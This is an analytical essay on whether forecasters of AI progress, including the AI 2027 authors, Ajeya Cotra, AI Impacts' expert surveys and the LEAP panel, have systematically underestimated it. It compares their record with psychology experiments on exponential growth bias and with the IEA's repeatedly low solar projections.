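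The numbers in *AI 2027* are not quite median forecasts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors traded some plausibility for detail. He said the overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. Kokotajlo expects faster progress than his co-authors do.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but this figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. They got between 58 and 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but over individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

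The grades for individual measures differ widely. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The grade for METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task, in human expert time, an AI can complete at a given success rate, depends on the curve used for comparison. From April 2025, the horizon at 80% success grew only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model.

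The same people guessed too low in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

By August the grade for *AI 2027* had also gone up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put real progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise came from removing some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which the scenario had set far too high. The largest remaining error concerned public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey they used. They also saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026. Lifland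 recalls in the update that he expected a superhuman AI coder around 2030, when their model gave December 2028, and he thinks 2030 now looks closer to right.

Three months later they revised again because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which meant that actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

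If METR is right, people whose forecasts were too high in 2025 then made a serious underestimate. But METR's estimate is uncertain, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The estimate is also about the speed of research inside one company, not benchmark progress.

A different measure from inside the companies suggests the opposite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the scenario were 111 times as long as those at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Some gap is expected because the scenario extrapolates a benchmark, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner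 than real work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied, and the difference between clean and messy tasks does not obviously explain that.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. The forecasts she registered on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Cotra remarked that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's usefulness.

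In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts for the end of the year. The one that later drew the most attention was for the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November 2025. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

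A horizon that doubles every d months for the 13 months from late November 2025 to the end of 2026 reaches

horizon = 4.82 hours × 2^(13/d).

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 months | 15 hours | Cotra's 20th percentile |
| 7 months | 17.5 hours | the older trend |
| 5.6 months | 24 hours | Cotra's median |
| 4.3 months | about 40 hours | Cotra's 80th percentile |
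| 4 months | 46 hours | the faster recent trend |

Cotra started from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her forecast to 24 because the doubling time might have shortened. On a logarithmic scale, 24 hours is only a third of the way from the long-run trend to the recent one. Even her 80th percentile was below what the recent trend would give if it continued, so she put the chance of reaching that value at less than one in five.

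METR's staff made a similar forecast. In an informal poll in late 2025, a dozen employees gave an average 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. That implies a median slightly above 20 hours. The longest horizon METR had published at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, and getting from there to 20 hours takes a doubling about every four and a half months, which is close to the fast trend. METR then published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, and getting from there to 20 hours takes a doubling only about every six months. The forecast was therefore fairly bold when the staff made it and cautious after the new result, unless they already knew that result when they were polled.

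In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March Cotra had called her January forecast much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). A single doubling in the rest of the year would reach its median of 24 hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which would require a doubling about every three and a half months after Opus 4.6.

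Cotra did not rely much on the 12-hour figure, which had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

The January forecast is therefore a miss by Cotra's own judgement, though METR may never be able to confirm it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That limit is barely above Cotra's 20th percentile, and METR cannot use these tasks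 to distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 100-hour one. The people polled at METR had anticipated this problem, and gave only about a 60% chance that METR would be able to report a comparable figure at all. A November METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warns that measurement is becoming more difficult.

Another of Cotra's January forecasts was about right as of the latest available figure. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model across many benchmarks, to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, continuing its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. In August the *AI 2027* team put it at 161, slightly below the pace she forecast. Her forecast for long programming tasks, written the same day, was apparently much too low.

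Cotra forecast that the three companies' revenue would reach $110 billion by December 2026. She described this as growth of about five times, her best guess for the previous year's growth. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and fivefold growth would have given a forecast of about $150 billion.

### Weighing an old trend against a new one

Before their April revision, Lifland and Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5.5 months, and Cotra's median forecast implied 5.6 months. Both figures fall between the old and new doubling times, and both soon looked too long.

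There were reasons in early 2026 to doubt that the new rate would last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent gain came from companies spending more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and such spending cannot keep growing as quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of all computing power. Someone who accepted this argument would have had a reason to forecast shorter horizons than the recent trend implied.

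A forecaster who gives even odds to a 7-month and a 4-month doubling time could sensibly set a median of about 28 hours, the geometric mean of the 17.5 and 46 hours that those trends imply. That forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 if the fast trend continues and too high by the same factor if the slow trend returns. The forecaster can't know in advance which will happen, so one undershoot of that size is weak evidence of bias. Cotra's median was below 28 hours, so she leaned mildly toward the old trend.

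Repeated underestimates are more telling when the forecaster has already adjusted for earlier ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes its author's surprise at Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2. The author thought this alone called for little change in expectations, because some models will always be large jumps. Opus 4.6 then beat the author's expectations again, even after the earlier surprise. This resembles the cautious learner who takes years to accept a single trend break, but these surprises came only a few months apart, and an ongoing acceleration would look the same.

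The weight these forecasters' errors deserve also depends on how many of their opinions are independent. All of them chose to forecast, the METR poll had at most twelve answers, and the groups overlap. Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, decided how the questions in the 2025 survey resolved and chose the scoring method. Cotra, who came third in that survey, has since joined the organisation whose measurements she was forecasting. The forecasters also react to the same news. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's report on Anthropic, many people re-evaluated how soon they expected advanced AI. The *AI 2027* team named that report as the largest single influence on its own revision.

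## Surveys of AI researchers and a repeated expert panel

Cotra and the *AI 2027* team revised their forecasts in public, but they are a few people who follow the same news. Two survey projects record how larger groups revise their forecasts. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, asking AI researchers about the future of their field. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel about once a month since 2025.

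Scoring a forecast shows how far off it was, and asking the same question again also shows how forecasters responded after learning the result. Forecasters biased toward low estimates may raise them after every surprise and still be too low the next time, but continual acceleration could produce the same pattern.

### Four waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in 2026. The survey samples people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, so a change between waves shows how opinion in the field moved, but not whether any one person changed their mind.

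The best-known question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, combined the answers from each survey into one forecast. It gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, then 13 years earlier in about one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

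Dates for particular tasks moved much less. AI Impacts repeated 32 questions about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and between 2022 and 2023 the expected dates moved one year earlier on average. They moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The two revisions are closer as a proportion of the time remaining. A task that was ten years away in 2022 would typically have been eight years away in 2023, a fifth less, while the expected wait for machines that can do everything fell from 37 years to 24, about a third less.

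Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 also said that their area of AI had advanced more in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Their answers don't depend on any benchmark and suggest that progress sped up. But the answers rely on memory, and half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so for many of them the second half was little more than the period around ChatGPT.

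### Milestones that came early and late

In February 2023, Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts for the same 32 tasks. AI Impacts had defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, by choosing to, do it within a year, so Levermore compared what AI had publicly achieved after six and a half years with what the researchers had forecast for five and a half. By Levermore's estimate, the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be achieved, and 10 had been.

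The individual forecasts were also sound. The researchers had given eight tasks a 50% chance of being achieved by dates that had since passed, and AI had achieved four of them. Levermore found that accuracy would have been worse if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer. So the researchers of 2016 did not generally forecast too early or too late, even though AI had moved faster than they expected on text and computer code and more slowly on games and robotics.

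Levermore had to judge which tasks counted as achieved, and put the plausible number between 7 and 15. If the number were 15, the 2016 forecasts would look too cautious.

The table sets some of these forecasts beside a mathematics question from the later waves.

| Task | Year of survey | Date given even odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2019 | Achieved by February 2023 |
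| Win at the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2016 | 2021 | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a human | 2016 | About 2022 | Not achieved by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved by February 2023 |
| Generate a video from a photograph | 2016 | 2026 | Achieved by February 2023 |
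| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Achieved in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | Achieved in 2026 |

The survey's most striking miss was in mathematics, where the median forecast from December 2024 was about 28 years too late. AI Impacts gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, as an example of the kind of problem it meant. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946, The Washington Post reported. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that formal validation of that solution could take several years, but that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

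The researchers' expected date had also moved later, from 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054 a year later. AI Impacts asks only some of its respondents about each task (around 250 in 2023), so the four-year shift may be chance. Still, there is no sign that a year of progress in AI mathematics had made the researchers expect a solution sooner.

A median forecast of 2054 still left some chance of success by 2026. If an event has the same chance of happening each year, and even odds of happening within 30 years, it has a 4 to 5% chance of happening in the first two. One or two such surprises among the survey's 39 tasks would not be remarkable. Todd picked out the mathematics question in hindsight, so judging the 2024 survey fairly would require scoring the whole list, as Levermore did for 2016.

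### How wording and method move the dates

In each wave, half the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings should produce matching answers, but people who give probabilities consistently expect slower progress. In 2023, respondents who gave years typically saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 20 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 30%. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and combined them, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 for those who gave probabilities.

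Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later than for every task. It's hard to see how machines could do all tasks but not all jobs, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Respondents to the occupation question had first considered when AI could replace four kinds of worker, including truck drivers and surgeons, which may have made them more cautious.

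Statistical choices also affect the results, some more than others. Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080, and the analysts fit a smooth curve to them. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so usually cannot pass through all three points. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, replaced the gamma distribution with a curve that matches every point, and the overall results barely changed.

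Two other choices had large effects. Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and used the median respondent's probability for each year where Grace and colleagues had used the average. This put the 50% date at 2073. Adamczewski was unsure whether the median is better than the average, so one survey supports headline dates a quarter of a century apart.

These objections do not explain the 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used the same wordings and method in both years. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 sample expected machines to outperform humans in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 sample. Wording cannot explain the missed mathematics forecast either. If it affected that question as much as the one about all tasks, answers given as years would have brought the date forward by about a decade, not 28 years.

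Who answers a survey could also bias its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. That would make the forecast dates too early, so it can't explain dates that were too late. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

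### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the general public answer the same questions, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Each numbered wave of the survey has a theme, such as robotics or the economy. Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can track how individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts cannot.

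In the fourth wave, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% within weeks, by the time the institute published the results.

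Todd gives a different figure for the end of 2025, 53%. The two figures are compatible because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. A score of 33% means five solved, and 53% means eight. Todd's figure probably comes from a stronger result that the institute did not yet have.

Such a small test also produces underestimates by chance. When the panellists answered, the best models had each solved one problem. A model with a one-in-five chance on every problem would solve five or more of the 15 about 16% of the time, but if five such models tried independently, at least one would do so about 59% of the time. The forecasts were for the best score, and the problems change over time, so a lucky result raises the record but an unlucky one does not lower it. Luck could therefore explain much of the 33% score. It is a poor explanation for a score of eight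 problems, which at least one of the five models would reach only about 2% of the time.

The LEAP panel expected a rise from one solved problem to 14%, which in log-odds was about 30% of the actual rise to eight solved problems. Hypermind's crowd had forecast about a quarter of the first year's gain on MATH. The LEAP panel's error, four years later, was nearly as large and appeared after a few weeks rather than a year. However, a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

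On FrontierMath, Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, and most panellists expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had correctly predicted the 40% in December 2024, with about eight months' less information than the LEAP panel. They were helped by OpenAI's own score for o3, which was higher than Epoch AI later measured. The panellists had reason to discount that score, but this can hardly account for so large a gap.

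Changes to the benchmark may have exaggerated the rise in 2026. In June, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A correct answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so corrections can raise scores even if models haven't improved. But even if all those errors had made their problems impossible to score on, 94% on the corrected set would correspond to roughly 55% on the old one, still far above Todd's forecast.

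LEAP's experts also disagreed about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. As a group they put the chance at about 60%, but a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%. Some of the sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution by 2040, with or without AI, would be about 45%. This was a seemingly reasonable basis for a low forecast, but it left out how quickly AI was improving.

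### The time-horizon forecast of April 2026

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked participants to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that an AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to the median forecasts for the end of the year.

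The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months from the start of the survey, which matches METR's older, slower trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had adopted a faster rate that April, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies a doubling about every four months. The panel could have used the faster trend because it was public, so this error is more likely to reflect bias than most of the errors discussed so far. In the panel's defence, many people expected the faster rate to fade, including some who had measured it.

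The panel's longer-range answers imply a sharp slowdown in progress. The median expert gave even odds that an AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about one and a quarter doublings. At the pace the experts expected for the rest of 2026, that would take until around September 2027. Taking until 2030 would require a doubling time of more than two years. Superforecasters gave 2028, which also implies a slowdown, and the public gave 2037.

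Many panellists probably answered the two questions without comparing their answers, though a panellist could have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, like a shortage of computing power. The December forecast followed a published trend, but the date for eight hours has no obvious source except a feeling that the capability must still be years away.

### Todd's scoring of forecasters and company leaders

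Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasters found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. It relies heavily on LEAP for the other groups and covers more than benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but Todd puts it at $100 billion already by July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

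Todd was both a contestant and the scorer, and chose which questions to show. The timing of the review also biases the results toward underestimates. A record score or revenue total can exceed a forecast for the end of 2026 before the deadline, but it cannot be known to have fallen short until the deadline passes. Any such forecast that had already failed by October must therefore have been too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high, but it cannot yet count as a miss. The deadline for the question about work tasks had passed, so this problem does not affect it, but an error of 1.7 points on one question is weak evidence.

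Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders also deserves some doubt. The rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. At the upper end, events took three times as long as promised, which is a larger proportional error than many of the underestimates. Leaders have a commercial interest in promising a lot, and they also see unreleased models that nobody else can judge. Their record could come from better information or from habitual optimism in a period when progress happened to be fast.

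In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made an unusually exact prediction of AI's breakthrough in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had estimated a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by December 2027.

Todd attributes the low figure of 7% partly to a mistaken view of mathematics. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd expected a larger gap between solving them and having a new idea. Todd's errors on benchmarks were instead about how to continue a trend, and Todd reports correcting those by the end of 2025 and forecasting better afterwards. No trend line connected benchmark problems with famous unsolved ones, so the 7% depended on a judgement about what kind of ability the tests measure.

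### What the revisions suggest

The eighth wave of LEAP repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

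These changes were modest and far from unanimous. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If all the participants had seen the same repeated evidence that AI was outpacing the panel's forecasts, fewer of them would probably have moved down.

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict their own next revision. If they expect to raise a forecast next month, they have reason to raise it today. Suppose new evidence justifies moving a forecast from 20% to 40%, but the forecaster closes only a quarter of the remaining gap each month. The forecast goes to 25%, then about 29%, then about 32%, and anyone who knew the habit could predict each step. Repeated revisions in one direction are therefore a sign of slow updating.

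Repeated upward revisions don't prove that forecasters are biased. Each AI model released in 2025 and 2026 provided new evidence, and a forecaster who took full account of each one would still have revised upward repeatedly if each was better than expected. Such a run of revisions is likely for a while after a trend break, as with the cautious learner in World B.

Forecast dates need separate treatment because time passes between surveys. Someone who thinks an event is equally likely in every year might give it even odds of happening within ten years. If a year passes without the event, they will still give it even odds within the next ten years, so their forecast date moves a year later. By that standard, the AI researchers whose date stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022 had already become more optimistic. The later shift to 2047 added to this slow revision, which isn't visible in the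 headline dates.

LEAP has only two answers to the question about impact, so it shows a single revision, and the formal test for slow updating needs many more. Superforecasters revised their answer twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the groups. In the fourth wave, experts usually expected more progress than superforecasters wherever the groups disagreed. By the eighth, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. They also expected the panel to agree that AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work by 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. A fixed tendency among superforecasters to guess low would not explain this change.

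That last date, like some others from LEAP, depends on how the panellists expect each other to vote. The institute had earlier asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. If such a figure rises from one wave to the next, panellists may expect more of AI, or they may only expect other panellists to be more impressed by it.

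## Laboratory experiments and forecasts of other technologies

AI progress may have sped up during the years covered by the tournaments and surveys, so their results cannot cleanly show whether people tend to forecast too low. An experimenter can remove that doubt by holding the growth rate constant, so that acceleration cannot cause an underestimate. Forecasts of other technologies are a messier check, but they were made by professionals using real data.

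### Continuing an exponential series

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant multiple. *Intuition and exponential growth* lists epidemics, compound interest and the adoption of new technologies among the processes that can grow this way.

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue short series of numbers by intuition. In a typical series, an index is 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in 1971 to 1975, and participants must estimate its value in 1980. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is about 22,000. In the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022).

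A simple formula describes these answers well, as Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, explain. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it as if it were

y = (α e^(βb))^x,

where b is the true growth rate, β is the share of that rate people take into account, and α is their general willingness to give large numbers. For most participants β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. In the example b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 multiplies by 1.22 each year and arrives at about 400 for 1980. Simply adding the latest yearly gain of 93 five times would give 613. People are often said to extend an exponential curve in a straight line, but this person does worse than that.

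In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology undergraduates three, five or seven numbers from the same stretch of an exponential curve. Estimates fell as the number of points rose, and differed by a factor of about three between three points and seven. This contradicted G. V. Jones's proposal that people fit a polynomial, such as a parabola, which bends upward less sharply than an exponential. A polynomial rises faster when it is fitted to more points, so people who see more points should give higher estimates if Jones is right. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the numbers lie closer together. In earlier experiments, people who continued a series one year at a time used the same multiplier at every step, which suggests that they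 recognised the type of growth but underestimated its rate.

In *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, Keren (1984) still considered the mental process unclear. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy, sometimes mistaking them for quadratic curves. People therefore do not underestimate every trend, which fits the 2022 tournament, where forecasters overestimated progress on hydrogen and carbon capture.

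### What reduces the underestimate

People estimate growth much better when it is presented as a decline. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series, the equivalent of showing land per person instead of population. The median student accounted for more than half of the true rate, compared with a fifth for rising series, and the best quarter answered correctly. By the time people make their estimate, a falling series has already covered most of the distance to the answer, and it cannot go below zero.

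Logarithmic plots, which show steady exponential growth as a straight line, sometimes help. In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30 (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic plots were about right, while those from ordinary plots were too low. When growth averaged 36% or more, the logarithmic plot was clearly better only if the ordinary plot's axis ran so high that early growth looked flat. In the experiment described in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, however, participants underestimated growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

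Earlier experimenters had found that warning people about the bias did little to correct it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, had more success. In March 2020, their American participants underestimated the growth in coronavirus cases over the previous five days by 45.7%. A three-sentence warning partly corrected such estimates in a second group. In a third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and then estimated the number 15 days later. The right answer, after five doublings, was 32 times the current number. Half first estimated the number at three-day intervals, and their final answers were 2.7 times as high as those of people who answered in one step.

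All these people knew the doubling time, but most of them were not in the habit of applying it repeatedly. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their instructions worked because the virus mattered so much to participants. An AI forecasting survey could use the same technique by asking for a forecast for every year up to 2030 instead of only for 2030.

### Experts make the same error, but a smaller one

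*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments. Both laypeople and experts clearly underestimated the effect of growth rates above 1% a year, though experts did so less. Paying participants for accuracy did not improve their estimates. One question, reproduced by Econlib (2009), asked how much national income rises in 25 years at 5% a year. The answer is about 239%, and roughly nine in ten participants guessed too low. Multiplying 25 by 5, which ignores compounding, gives 125%.

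*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople about the coronavirus pandemic's effects by the end of that year. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate laypeople, but still substantially underestimated the pandemic's extent.

An epidemic is a less clean test than a series of numbers, because lockdowns and changes in behaviour alter the growth rate. In five surveys between March and May 2020, American experts' median forecasts of US deaths by the end of the year ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, according to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. The reported total was 336,802, which fell inside their 90% interval every time, so a low median can be part of a reasonable forecast. All five surveys were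 about the same outcome, so they count as one miss, much like several AI benchmarks on which the same model exceeded forecasts.

### The solar scenarios

Solar power is the best-known case of repeated underestimates outside AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for future energy use in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. For years, the scenario that critics follow most closely assumed that the world would keep installing solar panels at the current rate. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how, each year as installations grew, the IEA raised the starting point to the latest figure and projected flat installations again. If the world installs the same number of panels each year, total capacity grows in a straight line.

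The main scenario in the 2018 edition had yearly solar installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In the 2025 edition's two scenarios, installations average 540 and 650 gigawatts a year up to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

According to a critic's paraphrase in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the IEA replies that a scenario is not a forecast. This is a serious point, because a scenario built on existing policies shows what would happen if governments did no more than they have promised. If they later do more, solar grows faster than the scenario without anyone having made a mistake.

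But the IEA also publishes actual forecasts, and some of those were low too. In 2021 it raised its forecast of that year's new renewable capacity to nearly 40% above its May 2020 figure (Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021)). Part of that error was unrelated to exponential growth, because the agency had expected the pandemic to hold back construction. Commercial forecasters, whose clients pay for accuracy, did little better. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 gigawatts of solar in 2021, and later raised this to 160 to 209. Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024, but they reached about 135 in 2020.

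The errors were also concentrated in solar, the fastest-growing part of the energy system. A study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, covered in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated it. Projections of total energy demand, which changes slowly, were largely accurate.

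The IEA's underestimates of solar fit the definition of bias better than any others described so far, because the IEA saw new installation figures every year and kept erring in the same direction for over a decade. But continuing the exponential trend would have overestimated solar. In 2015 a simple extrapolation put solar at 20% of energy consumption by 2027, while an IEA scenario favourable to renewables had it at 16% of electricity in 2050. In late 2026 solar is still far below 20% of the world's energy.

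### How wrong simple extrapolation usually is

That extrapolation comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015; a different Farmer from the one who studied interest-rate forecasts). The paper is mainly about technology costs, and it works out how large forecast errors should be when a trend does not change.

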